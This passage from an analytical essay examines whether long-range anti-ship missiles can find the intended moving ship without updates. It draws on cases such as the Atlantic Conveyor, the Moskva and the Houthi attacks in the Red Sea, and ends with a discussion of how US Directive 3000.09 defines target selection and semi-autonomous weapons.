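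The argument about hits is reasonable for an all-out war in the middle of the ocean, where sinking an escort instead of a cruiser still has some military value. It is much weaker near busy shipping lanes or in a crisis, when a government may have approved an attack on one particular ship. The psychological effect is plausible, but there is no obvious way to measure it. American commanders might also have been reluctant to use a missile known to hit neutral ships.

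The Navy retired the missile in the early 1990s. The U.S. Naval Institute's history gives targeting as one reason, but the collapse of the Soviet threat was another. Air University's 1985 history, *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, calls target acquisition the most difficult aspect of long-range anti-ship missiles, but suggests the main question might be whether there were enough hostile ships to justify this missile. Once the Soviet fleet cut back its distant deployments, the Navy had few targets left for it.

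The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that a missile can never find the right ship alone. By then, the satellite system of the 1980s had greatly improved targeting. It reported neutral ships as well as hostile ones, so planners could finally know about the freighters near a target. Hess and Holland don't report any test of the anti-ship Tomahawk with the full system, so the missile's success rate under the best conditions remains unknown.

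The surveillance network proved more useful than the missile. According to Naval Gazing, the coalition used it during the 1991 Gulf War to direct ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels while enforcing the blockade of Iraq. Boarding parties could then check what each vessel was carrying, and a wrong identification meant a wasted trip.

### Has recognition improved since?

In the 1970s, navies could identify some individual ships by their radars. Holland describes how American patrol aircraft, warships and submarines measured small differences between radars so that analysts could match a signal to a particular ship. A missile with a good enough receiver could use those measurements to search for a specific ship, as long as that ship was transmitting.

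LRASM's infrared seeker gives it a way to recognise a silent ship too. gCaptain describes the missile's purpose as destroying specific targets within groups of ships, which the old Tomahawk struggled to do in the simulation. In the 2013 test, LRASM hit the assigned vessel out of three, which was a good result, but a missile choosing at random would have hit it one time in three.

19FortyFive reports that during a multinational exercise, an LRASM flew in a programmed direction and then detected, classified and hit the former assault ship Tarawa without external guidance. Organisers of such exercises keep other shipping well away from the target. A hit therefore shows that the missile can find a ship, but provides little evidence that it can reject the wrong ones.

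The improved target library planned for LRASM C-3 and the machine learning reported in the trade press look promising. A better library could lower q for the ship types it contains, though perhaps not for an unusual fishing boat or a rebuilt freighter. The published accounts give no error rate, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether the share of false contacts rejected would rise from, say, 20% to 50%, which would hardly matter, or from 80% to 95%.

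Measuring such a rate takes many encounters with ships that the missile should reject. A seeker would have to reject 59 such ships in a row to show with 95% confidence that q is below 5%, and 299 to show that q is below 1%. The 16 test flights that DOT&E wanted for the new anti-ship Tomahawk would give only 48 encounters, even if each took the missile past three other ships.

Most of these encounters can be staged without firing a missile. Hatch and colleagues describe captive flights in the 1970s, in which an aircraft carried the Harpoon's seeker while a simulator directed jamming at it. A navy could fly a modern seeker past hundreds of ordinary merchant ships in the same way and count the mistakes. The US Navy may already do so, but the public would probably not see the results. DOT&E planned to put its findings on the effectiveness of recent Tomahawk modifications in a classified report.

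A rate measured on cooperative merchant ships would still overstate how often a seeker finds the right ship in war. An enemy can switch off a warship's radars, sail it among freighters, or disguise other vessels as warships. The cargo containers and imitation radar signals in LRASM's 2013 test suggest a cheap way to create such decoys. A useful test would have to include them as well as ordinary traffic.

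## What has combat at sea shown?

The combat record of anti-ship missiles begins in 1967, when Egyptian boats off Port Said fired four Soviet-made Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer Eilat and hit it with three. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, collected the known cases up to 1992. Missiles hit 91% of the time against ships with no defences, 68% against warships that could have defended themselves but didn't, and 26% against warships that did.

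These figures are little evidence of how well a missile can find a ship after a long flight. The Styx had a range of about 25 nautical miles (46 kilometres) and the Israeli Gabriel about 12 (22 kilometres). At 900 km/h, a missile covers 22 kilometres in a minute and a half, while a 30-knot ship moves 1.4 kilometres. The 91% also comes mostly from the Iran–Iraq "tanker war" of the 1980s, in which 52 of 53 French-built Exocet missiles hit unprotected merchant ships.

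Schulte's totals also include hits on the wrong ship. In the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, Syrian missile boats sheltered behind merchant ships near Latakia and Tartus and came out only to fire. Four of the eleven Israeli missiles that hit ships in those two battles hit merchant vessels, and Schulte counts these as hits on defenceless targets. The thesis also lists the two Exocets that struck the Atlantic Conveyor in 1982 both as misses against a frigate and as hits on the merchant ship. Leaving out the tanker war, at least 6 of the roughly 64 recorded hits, nearly one in ten, were on merchant ships that the attackers probably hadn't aimed at. The ranges were so short that the target had almost no time to move.

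According to Schulte, decoys and jamming defeated every salvo when an alert crew used them, and none of the 47 or more Styx missiles fired in 1973 hit. In 1986, three of six American Harpoons fired at Libyan forces missed, probably because the Libyans had tricked the Americans into firing at phantom targets.

### The Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet at a British carrier group. Both missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores, and twelve people died. In *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, Brooks (2022), who had served as an officer on the ship, reconstructed the attack from ships' logs, declassified reports and the memories of people who were there.

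The Argentines had estimated the carriers' position by tracking British Harrier jets on radar as they returned to the ships. The two pilots approached at low altitude with their radars off, climbed twice to look for the ships, and chose the largest of the three they detected. They released the missiles within 30 miles of it. An Exocet flew about 10 miles a minute on inertial guidance, without updates, so the flight took at most about three minutes. Even a 30-knot ship would have moved less than 3 kilometres in that time. The seekers would have switched on about five miles from the expected position, half a minute before impact.

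The frigate HMS Ambuscade lay between the aircraft and the carrier HMS Hermes. Ambuscade fired chaff, strips of reflective material that produce a false radar echo. After the missiles had passed through the chaff, their seekers had to find another target. Hermes was releasing chaff and heading straight towards the missiles, which reduced its radar echo. The Atlantic Conveyor, about a mile away, had no chaff and had just turned its side towards them.

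Brooks thinks a miscommunication may have caused the turn. Hermes ordered the ship to turn to a course of 040 degrees, but a turn of 40 degrees would have pointed its stern at the missiles, as the British had planned. There is no record of what the officers meant to order, so this is a guess. Still, it is quite possible that a merchant ship's heading determined which ship the missiles hit.

Accounts differ on the intended target. Schulte, like the British admiral in command, thought the pilots had fired at Ambuscade. Brooks argues that it was Hermes, because the pilots reported two large ships behind a smaller one. A British minister said in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1983) that the pilots had fired at the carrier group, and that the missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area. In all these accounts, the missiles hit a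 ship that neither pilot had chosen.

Better updates would hardly have helped, because the position was good enough to bring the missiles to the right group of ships and the mistake came after the seekers had taken over. In the earlier model of mistaking one ship for another, a seeker that accepts any large echo has a q close to 1, so even one other large ship nearby is a serious problem. A person watching the seeker's radar picture might have noticed the error, but would have had only seconds to correct it.

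### The Moskva, 2022

Forty years later, two Ukrainian Neptune missiles sank the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Russia did not acknowledge a missile strike until January 2026, when a Moscow military court convicted a Ukrainian commander in absentia. According to The Moscow Times' *Military Court Admits Ukrainian Missile Strike Sank Moskva Cruiser* (2026), the court said two missiles had hit the ship and listed 20 sailors killed, 24 injured and 8 missing. Mediazona's *Battleship in court* (2026) reports that the court later deleted the press release containing the admission.

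The cruiser Moskva was about 120 kilometres from the Ukrainian coast. Ukrainska Pravda's *Sinking the Moskva* (2022) reports that the missile crew expected a flight of just over six minutes, but the missile would have to travel at almost the speed of sound to arrive in that time. Beyond the Horizon's *Analysis of the Sunken Russian Cruiser Moskva* gives the Neptune's speed as about 900 km/h, at which the flight would take eight minutes. A former French pilot quoted by The Economist implied a flight of about ten minutes. In six to ten minutes, a ship at 30 knots moves about 6 to 9 kilometres. The Moskva's speed at launch is unknown, although it was moving under its own power after the strike.

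It's also unclear who located the ship. Ukrainska Pravda's sources say that an ordinary radar, which normally reached no further than 18 kilometres, showed a large target 120 kilometres away. They think low cloud reflected the signal back to the sea. More likely, a layer of air bent the radar waves along the surface, which occasionally lets radars detect ships far beyond the horizon. American newspapers and magazines reported instead that Ukraine had asked its allies to confirm the position, and that a US patrol aircraft had supplied it. According to the encyclopaedia article *Sinking of the Moskva*, a US official acknowledged giving Ukraine "a range of intelligence". A Ukrainian military source told Ukrainska Pravda that satellites could always detect the cruiser, and that the difficulty was getting it within range.

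It is unknown whether the missiles received updates. The Economist says drones may have sent them the ship's position, so that their radars could stay off until about the last two minutes. Ukrainska Pravda's account makes this less likely, because its sources say that drones could not see through the cloud that day and that drone operators refused to fly out afterwards to check for damage.

Even without updates, this was not a hard search. The operator discussed the detection for several minutes before ordering the launch. If the discussion took five minutes and the flight eight, a 30-knot ship could have been anywhere within 12 kilometres of where it was detected. One pass with a 20-kilometre swath would cover 92% of that area. According to Ukrainska Pravda, only one ship of that size could have been in that part of the Black Sea, so the seekers probably had to reject few false contacts.

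An intelligence source told the outlet that the damaged cruiser then tried to get behind a group of offshore gas platforms, because another missile would reach the platforms first. If that was the plan, the Russian crew expected the missile's seeker to mistake a fixed steel structure for a ship.

The Neptune had also failed in combat earlier, in late February 2022, when Ukraine fired three at Russian landing ships and none reached them. The crews had set the missiles to fly at more than 120 metres instead of 5 or 6, to protect the city of Odesa beneath their path, and the Russians probably shot them down. Specialists later found the same faulty part in all the missiles they inspected. Neither problem had anything to do with finding a moving ship, so these three launches don't count as failed searches.

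### Missiles and drones in the Red Sea

From November 2023, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. The White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025) reports 174 attacks on US warships and 145 on commercial vessels by March 2025. Other counts are lower because they define an attack differently. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2024) listed 94 incidents involving merchant ships by 24 August 2024. *New MARAD Advisory Urges Ships to Disable AIS Tracking in Red Sea* (Schuler, 2026) reports more than 100 for the whole campaign up to October 2025.

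No public source gives a complete count of hits and misses by weapon. The National Interest's *The Houthis Proved Ballistic Missiles Can Hit Moving Vessels* estimated early on, when 18 ships had reportedly been struck, that drones had hit 67% of the merchant ships they targeted and ballistic missiles 30%, but that neither had hit a warship. After a combined missile and drone attack in September 2024, the Pentagon again said that no US ship had been hit, according to Military Times' *All the Houthi-US Navy incidents in the Middle East* (2024).

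The difference in how warships and merchant ships have fared is weak evidence about seekers. Warships can shoot back, manoeuvre sharply and stop broadcasting their position. Naval forces also intercepted about 60% of the attacks on shipping in roughly the first ten months of the campaign. When a destroyer shoots down a drone 20 kilometres from a tanker, nobody learns whether the drone would have found the tanker.

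Merchant ships gave the Houthis much of the tracking data they needed by broadcasting their name, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which uses radio transponders to help prevent collisions. Maritime Global Security's *Interim Industry Transit Advice, Southern Red Sea and Gulf of Aden* (2024) warned crews that AIS could give the Houthis a ship's exact position in real time. It said that Houthi cruise missiles had sophisticated terminal guidance, but the ballistic missiles had poor guidance or none and mostly flew to a geographical coordinate. The Houthis chose this coordinate by dead reckoning, projecting the ship's position forward from its last known course and speed.

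Dead reckoning can work because the flight is short. A ballistic missile covers 300 kilometres in roughly four minutes, and a merchant ship at 15 knots moves 1.9 kilometres in that time. If the ship holds its course and the attacker knows its speed to within 0.4 knots, the predicted position will be off by at most about 50 metres, less than the length of most of these ships. AIS reports speed to a tenth of a knot. But if the ship turns by 20 degrees just after launch, it will be about 640 metres from the predicted point. This is why the industry advised ships that had switched off AIS to also change course and speed.

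On 30 August 2024, a ballistic missile fell 50 metres from the bow of the merchant ship Groton, 130 nautical miles (240 kilometres) east of Aden, and another fell 50 metres from the stern an hour and a half later (JMIC, 2024). At 12 knots, the ship would have moved 33 kilometres between the two shots, so the Houthis must have had a newer position for the second. It is unknown whether that position came from AIS, a boat or another source. The missiles' guidance is unknown too, though a simple seeker could also explain two such near misses.

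Switching off AIS probably helped, but it is unclear how much. The European Union's naval mission found that only 6% of missile attacks hit ships with AIS off over an eight-month period, TradeWinds reported. Measuring the effect would require the rate for ships that kept transmitting over the same months. The earlier 30% estimate covers different months and only ballistic missiles, so it can't be used for this comparison. The Houthis also attacked ships with AIS off, and Maritime Global Security thought they probably tracked ships through several sources. In March 2026, the US Maritime Administration advised American crews in the area to consider turning AIS off and limiting their other transmissions, Schuler reports.

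Drones had a harder problem because they fly slowly. At 180 km/h, a drone needs 100 minutes to fly 300 kilometres, and a 15-knot ship moves 46 kilometres in that time. Many flights were much shorter. In December 2023, a drone hit the tanker Strinda 15 nautical miles off the Yemeni port of Mokha, according to IMO, the UN's shipping agency. If the launch site was on the nearby coast, the flight took under ten minutes. Two days later, two drones missed the tanker Ardmore Encounter.

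The drones and missiles that flew farthest probably had outside help locating their targets. By mid-2024, the Houthis were using small boats to follow ships and send their positions to missile and drone crews. For the most distant targets, Houthi or Iranian vessels may have tracked the ship and sent corrections to drones in flight. Lloyd's List Intelligence describes a drone strike on the container ship MSC Orion on 26 April 2024 as the first successful attack in the Indian Ocean. The strike is one of the best candidates for a long flight to a moving ship, but the launch point, flight time and any in-flight updates are not publicly established, so it doesn't show that a drone found the ship unaided.

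The Houthis also attacked ships by mistake, for two reasons. Some missiles hit a vessel near the intended one because of poor targeting, according to Maritime Global Security, which advised crews to think carefully about the distance between ships. In other cases, the Houthis hit the ship they intended to hit but had outdated information about who owned it. A more accurate seeker would reduce the first kind of error, but it would make strikes based on outdated ownership information more likely to succeed.

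Some of the most destructive attacks took place at close range. In July 2025, the Houthis sank two bulk carriers in the southern Red Sea. Crisis24 reports that they used many small boats, rocket-propelled grenades and explosive uncrewed boats, and that they boarded one carrier, the Magic Seas, to plant explosives. People near the ship could see what they were attacking and try again after a miss. Long-range fire also continued. JMIC (2025) recorded a missile hit that injured two crew members on a vessel in the Gulf of Aden on 29 September 2025.

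### Ukraine's uncrewed boats

Ukraine's uncrewed boats cover long distances, but a person normally steers them at the end. Clark writes in *Sea Drones in the Russia-Ukraine War Inspire New Tactics* that three to five Magura V5 boats probably travel to a waiting area on their own, using GPS. Operators then choose when to attack, watch video sent over the Starlink satellite network and steer the boats into the target from several directions. The larger Sea Baby can carry its explosives up to 1,000 kilometres, according to Marine Technology News' *Ukraine's Drone Success Shapes US Pacific 'Hellscape' Strategy* (2024).

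At 25 knots, such a journey takes almost 22 hours. A 30-knot warship could travel 1,200 kilometres in that time, further than the boat. Attacking a ship at sea from that distance therefore requires continuous tracking, a lucky encounter or a ship that stays in the area. Clark writes that Ukraine also used commercial satellite images and off-the-shelf drones, which could supply the tracking. Several of the best-known attacks were in or near the port of Sevastopol, where ships were much easier to find.

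The boats' share of the damage is uncertain. Ukrainian officials and analysts told Marine Technology News that Ukraine had sunk or damaged up to a third of the Black Sea Fleet, but this figure also includes attacks with Neptunes and foreign-made missiles. There is also no public count of the boats that set out, so nobody can calculate a success rate for attacks on moving ships.

If the satellite link fails during the final approach, the operator can no longer see the target or steer. Depending on its programming, the boat might stop, hold its last course or use GPS to return to a place where the link worked, but none of these would let it follow a turning ship. Clark reports that Russia jams both Starlink and GPS around the Kerch Strait, where it is protecting a bridge. A boat can reach a bridge using coordinates alone, so jamming GPS makes sense there. In an attack on a moving ship, losing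 the video would matter more than losing GPS.

These attacks are good evidence that updates and human control can solve the problem of a moving ship, at least when the link survives. They provide much less evidence about onboard reacquisition, because Ukraine's operators usually reacquired the targets themselves.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. The destroyer USS Spruance fired a black Tomahawk that day, according to Naval News' *Operation Epic Fury's Tomahawk Fires* (2026). Sauer and Fabey (2026) judged in the Janes article *Iran conflict 2026* that this was probably the first combat use of the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, the new anti-ship version. They based this on the missile's resemblance to pictures in a March 2025 NAVAIR briefing and on President Trump's statement that US forces had sunk nine Iranian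 warships.

The photograph is reasonable evidence of the missile's type but poor evidence of its target, because the anti-ship Tomahawk can also attack targets on land and a picture of a launch doesn't show where the missile went. Trump did not say which weapon sank the nine ships, and Sauer and Fabey do not match the black missile to any of them. Naval News could verify between 90 and 117 Tomahawk launches by 27 March, only four of them from the Spruance. It also cites a CSIS estimate of 319 launches in the first week, so the public did not see most of them.

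Even a confirmed hit on a warship would not by itself show that the missile had reacquired a moving target. The missile needed only coordinates if the ship was in port, and it could have received updates until shortly before impact if an American aircraft was tracking the ship at sea. The attack would count as a test of onboard reacquisition only if the flight time was known, the target was moving and the missile went without updates for a period. None of these is publicly established for the Spruance's missile.

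Merchant ships were also attacked in the Gulf during the same war. gCaptain's *Gulf Ship Attacks Show No Pattern of Western Targeting* reports that projectiles hit the container ship One Majesty and the bulk carrier Mayuree Naree, whose crew abandoned ship after an engine-room fire. "Projectile" could mean a missile, a drone or a shell. It is also unclear whether either ship was under way. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had almost stopped, so many ships in the region may have been waiting at anchor. The apparent lack of a pattern among the ships hit is consistent with either deliberate attacks on shipping in general or weapons that couldn't tell one ship from another.

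### How many of these cases test the argument?

A direct test of the argument for onboard reacquisition needs a long flight, a moving ship and no usable updates. The table compares the main cases on these points.

| Case | Range | Flight or travel time | Ship moving? | Who or what located it | Updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Conveyor, 1982 | Under 30 miles | About 3 min | Yes | Attacking aircraft | None | Wrong ship hit |
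| Moskva, 2022 | About 120 km | 6–10 min | Unknown at launch | Disputed | Unknown | Intended ship sunk |
| MSC Orion, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Ship hit |
| Groton, 2024 | Unknown | Probably minutes | Probably | Unknown, perhaps AIS | Unknown | Two misses by 50 m |
| Ukrainian boats, from 2022 | Up to 1,000 km | Up to a day | Sometimes | Satellites, drones, boat cameras | Live video | Several ships hit |
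| Black Tomahawk, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gulf merchant ships, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least two hit |

None of these cases is known to meet all three conditions. The Atlantic Conveyor comes closest on the last two, but the flight was too short for the ship's movement to matter much. The MSC Orion might qualify if the drone flew a long way without outside tracking, but it seems more likely that it had some. The black Tomahawk could turn out to be a real test if the US Navy publishes the details.

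The lack of tests is partly due to how commanders choose their shots. They prefer to fire when the ship is close and they have a recent position for it, and they have little reason to use an expensive missile on a search that will probably fail. Ukraine's crews had known for weeks roughly where the Moskva was, but fired when it came within reach. Easy shots are therefore overrepresented in combat records, and their hit rates overstate how often a missile would hit if it had to search alone after an hour's flight.

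The record looks better still because it includes attacks on ships in port and ships that broadcast their position. The Houthis' results against merchant vessels with AIS on can't be applied to a warship that has switched off its transmitters and is trying to hide. Air defences make the record look worse, because they destroy weapons that might have found their targets.

Failed searches are also easy to miss. The crew, owners and insurers all report a missile hit on a tanker, but if a missile searches empty ocean until it runs out of fuel, perhaps only the people who launched it know, and they have little reason to tell anyone. A hit on the wrong ship attracts attention, but outsiders can recognise the error only if they know which ship the attacker meant to hit. Governments also keep guidance details secret, because an enemy who knew how a missile searches could build better decoys.

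Advocates of onboard reacquisition can say that no recent war has forced a navy to fire over such distances against an enemy able to cut its links. Sceptics can reply that attackers found other solutions when the distances grew. The Houthis sent boats to follow ships, and Ukraine kept a person watching the video. Both readings fit the record, but the wrong-ship hits of 1973 and 1982 happened within a few minutes of launch, so distance had little to do with them.

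## Who has chosen the target when the weapon finds it alone?

An officer who orders an attack on a ship has to describe the ship in terms a missile can use. The description may be a position an aircraft measures every few seconds, a particular radar signal, an outline in infrared, or just an echo above a certain size. The looser the description, the more ships fit it, and the more the result depends on the missile's software.

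### What people fix before launch

Orders to attack ships range from very specific to very loose:

- **One tracked ship.** An aircraft or satellite follows the ship, and updates keep the search area so small that no other ship is in it. The seeker only has to detect something and steer towards it.
- **One ship within a group.** Officers know where the group is and which ship they want. The seeker has to tell that ship from its neighbours, as LRASM did with three vessels in 2013.
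- **A class of ship.** Officers specify a type, such as one design of destroyer, and an area. Any ship of that type will do, and nobody needs to know before launch which one it will be.
- **Any ship in an area.** Officers fix only the place and the time, which is reasonable only if they are sure that every ship there is an enemy.

A commander can also order an attack on a group without choosing which member to hit. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that work this way on land. An operator selects a cluster of targets, a carrier releases smaller guided munitions over it, and each selects one target in the cluster without human intervention. A salvo fired at a flotilla is similar if nobody assigns the missiles to particular ships.

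A missile can move from the first kind of order towards the last during a single flight, with no change to its software. Suppose a commander orders an attack on one destroyer. The missile uses the latest report to determine where to search and a stored description of the destroyer's class to determine what to accept. There is one other ship per 150 square kilometres, as in the earlier coastal example, and one other warship the seeker cannot tell apart from the target per 6,000 square kilometres. The table gives the averages for a target that can sail at 30 knots.

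| Age of newest position when the search starts | Radius | Other ships in the circle | Chance of at least one lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 2 km | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| 10 min | 9 km | 2 | 4% |
| 33 min | 31 km | 20 | 39% |
| 1 h 33 min | 86 km | 156 | 98% |

When the target's position is two minutes old, the order amounts to "this ship", because nothing else is likely to be within reach. After ten minutes, the seeker has to reject a couple of other vessels. The 33-minute row matches the 500-kilometre flight without updates, and by then there is a substantial chance that more than one ship fits the description. If the report was already an hour old at launch, about four other warships fit the description on average. The order then amounts to "a destroyer of this class within 86 kilometres", although the commander meant one ship and the missile is running the same program.

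Bad weather can further weaken the commander's control over which ship is hit. If fog blocks a missile's infrared camera and it falls back on radar, it may accept any large echo, much as the Exocets did in 1982.

### How old is the last human decision?

While the link works, an officer can call off the attack until shortly before impact, so letting the missile continue is also a decision. Without a link, the last decision is the launch. In the earlier examples, that happens between seven minutes before arrival, for a short-range subsonic missile, and more than five and a half hours before, for a propeller drone. The information behind the decision is even older because the report also took time to arrive.

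Even a careful check for civilian ships before firing can be out of date when the missile arrives. A ferry at 15 knots moves 15 kilometres while a subsonic missile flies 500 kilometres, and 49 kilometres while it flies 1,600. To know which ships could be near the target on arrival, the officer would have to check the sea for that distance all round it and predict each ship's course. The target's crew may also surrender during the flight, or the two governments may agree to a ceasefire, and a missile without a communications link will attack anyway.

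Searching for a target adds to the time between the decision to launch and the end of the weapon's flight. In the December 1976 test of the first anti-ship Tomahawk, the search roughly doubled the flight time.

### Selection by order or by matching

On one of the two main views, the order view, the commander selected the target by ordering an attack on a particular destroyer, and the seeker only carries out that choice. CNAS points out that American weapons have had autonomous functions for eight decades. If homing on a ship counted as choosing it, people would have handed that choice to machines long ago. The order view also implies that a better seeker gives the commander more control, because the missile is more likely to hit the ship the commander had in mind.

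On the matching view, the decisive selection happens when software compares the ships it has detected with the order and accepts one. Until then, the order only describes a target. The software's choice determines which ship's crew is in danger.

The obvious objection to the matching view is that it covers too much, since even a simple homing torpedo compares what it detects with a stored criterion. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, similarly notes that the usual definition of autonomous weapons includes "mundane platforms" that militaries have had for decades. It warns against "phantom concerns" based on misunderstandings of the technology. A defender of the matching view can reply that old torpedoes do select targets, but that this is harmless when only one ship is within reach.

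The two views fit together because the software's share of the selection grows with the time since the last update. For a rough count, suppose 2,000 ships are at sea in the region. With a fresh report, the order narrows these to one, and the software has nothing to choose between. After 33 minutes without updates in the coastal example, the order narrows them only to 21, and the software has to choose one of those. People who debate the missile in general will miss this dependence on time.

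#### The destroyer that left

Suppose the commander orders an attack on a destroyer called Alpha, and the link then fails. Alpha sails away, and Bravo, a ship of the same design, is at Alpha's predicted position when the missile arrives. The seeker registers Bravo as a match, and the missile hits it.

On the order view, the commander selected Alpha and nobody selected Bravo, so the hit on Bravo was an accident, like a shell falling long. But a shell would have hit anything at that point, whereas this missile would have flown past a tanker. The missile distinguished Bravo from a tanker; the commander didn't know Bravo was there.

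The matching view explains the hit more easily, because the software compared Bravo with the stored description and accepted it. But the software would have made the same comparison if Alpha had stayed, so the matching view implies that the software selects the target even when everything goes to plan. That seems exaggerated if an aircraft was tracking Alpha until a minute before impact and no other ship was nearby.

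The matching view better explains why the missile hit Bravo. But it doesn't relieve the commander of responsibility, because the commander chose to launch on a description that could fit another ship.

How serious the mistake is depends on whose ship Bravo was. An enemy destroyer is normally a lawful target in war, so the commander might welcome the hit, unless the government had approved an attack on Alpha alone. Hitting a neutral warship would be a disaster. Pakistan's navy, for example, operates frigates of a Chinese design, so in a war between the United States and China, a seeker that recognised only the design could accept a neutral ship as its target.

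The wording of the order also matters. If the commander had ordered an attack on any enemy destroyer of that class in the area, hitting an enemy Bravo would have been a success, even though the flight, software and damage would have been the same.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense set out its policy on such weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, and updated it in a revised version (2023). Scharre (2023) led the working group that drafted the original and has published an annotated copy of the revision.

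The 2023 text defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It is semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than on the technology's sophistication. A crude missile that attacks any large echo in an area can therefore be autonomous, and an advanced one semi-autonomous.

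A specific target group is a discrete group, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". The definition excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target". A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore be ordered to attack one tracked ship, one ship within a group or a particular flotilla. A missile meant to attack any destroyer of a given class, or any ship in an area, would be autonomous.

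The directive allows autonomous weapons, but two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most of them before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems that an operator supervises. Before development, the senior officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's target selection logic and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". That is the most important check for a missile that searches among civilian ships, but these officials don't have to make it if the missile is labelled semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons still need legal review and testing. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

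Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a "human in the loop", contrary to common belief. Neither version of the directive contains the phrase, and both call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service does use "human in the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous weapons. By that usage, a person is in the loop if an operator selected the target before launch, even if the missile has been out of contact for an hour.

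#### Weapons that home after launch

Directive 3000.09 has a provision for "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions, which detect their target only after leaving the launcher, as a long-range anti-ship missile does. Such a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones that an operator selected. The acquisition basket is the area where the seeker can detect a target when it switches on.

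Under this test, the way people use the weapon keeps it semi-autonomous. Officers can obtain a fresh report, choose a clear route and switch the seeker on late. The definition doesn't include the seeker's ability to reject the wrong ship, though better recognition would help in practice.

The provision sets no minimum probability. In the coastal example, an officer with a two-minute-old report can be almost certain that no other ship is in the circle. With a 33-minute-old report, there are 20 others on average. No procedure can remove them, so the officer may still have "maximized" the probability in the sense that nothing better was possible. It also isn't clear whether civilian ships count as "targets". If only warships that match the description count, the chance that the selected ship is the only one in the circle is about 61% after 33 minutes and 2% with the report that was an hour old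 at launch. Calling the 2% case semi-autonomous would be a stretch, but the text doesn't rule it out.

In the case of Alpha and Bravo, the missile remains semi-autonomous because the definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to engage, and the commander intended it to engage Alpha. Hitting Bravo is an "unintended engagement", which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive lists jamming, decoys and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. It requires designers to reduce the risk of such failures to "acceptable levels", but again gives no number.

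Another rule, which may be more useful, requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the revision added the area. A missile without a link can't get input, so it has to stop once it reaches either limit. The rule could have saved Bravo if the commander had allowed the missile to search only while Alpha was likely to be within a few kilometres of its last known position, but a limit of two hours and 100 kilometres would have made no difference.

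#### The change in the definition of selection

The 2012 text defined target selection as the "determination" that a target or group "is to be engaged". This fits the order view well, since deciding to attack a ship sounds like a commander's job. The 2023 text defines it as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

Identification could mean either naming Alpha before launch or recognising a ship as Alpha on arrival. The definition of semi-autonomous weapons complicates this, because it lets software handle "identifying potential targets" while an operator keeps control over selection. Under the 2012 wording, software could identify targets while a human determined which to engage. The 2023 wording makes selection a kind of identification, so the boundary between the two is less clear. The new wording gives the matching view more support,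 although the drafters may not have intended this.

The revision also dropped a rule about lost communications. Under the 2012 text, if communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The rule probably applied to a missile on an uncrewed boat but not to one fired by a destroyer, and it would have let either missile keep looking for Alpha. Dropping it may have little practical effect, because the general definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies something similar, but no other passage specifically covered what a weapon may attack after its link fails.

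#### Does a scattered group still count?

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, applies the directive to a land case that closely resembles the destroyer's. Aircraft detect a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it. The formation seems to qualify as a specific target group, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan considers it uncertain whether the swarm may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within the original search area.

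Tan says such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the original group. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether, or how, the commander was responsible. Tan wants the Pentagon to say how tightly bounded a target group must be.

The same problem would arise if Alpha and Bravo belonged to a flotilla that dispersed after launch. An order to attack the flotilla would cover Bravo as long as the ships stayed together. Once they were 50 kilometres apart among other traffic, the missile could no longer use their formation to recognise them. It would have to search by ship type, which the definition excludes.

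#### A rewrite in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually thereafter, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty revision, asking what would limit the danger if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel was working on its own rules.

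The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Tan described the review as still under way, so a new text may since have changed the 2023 definitions.

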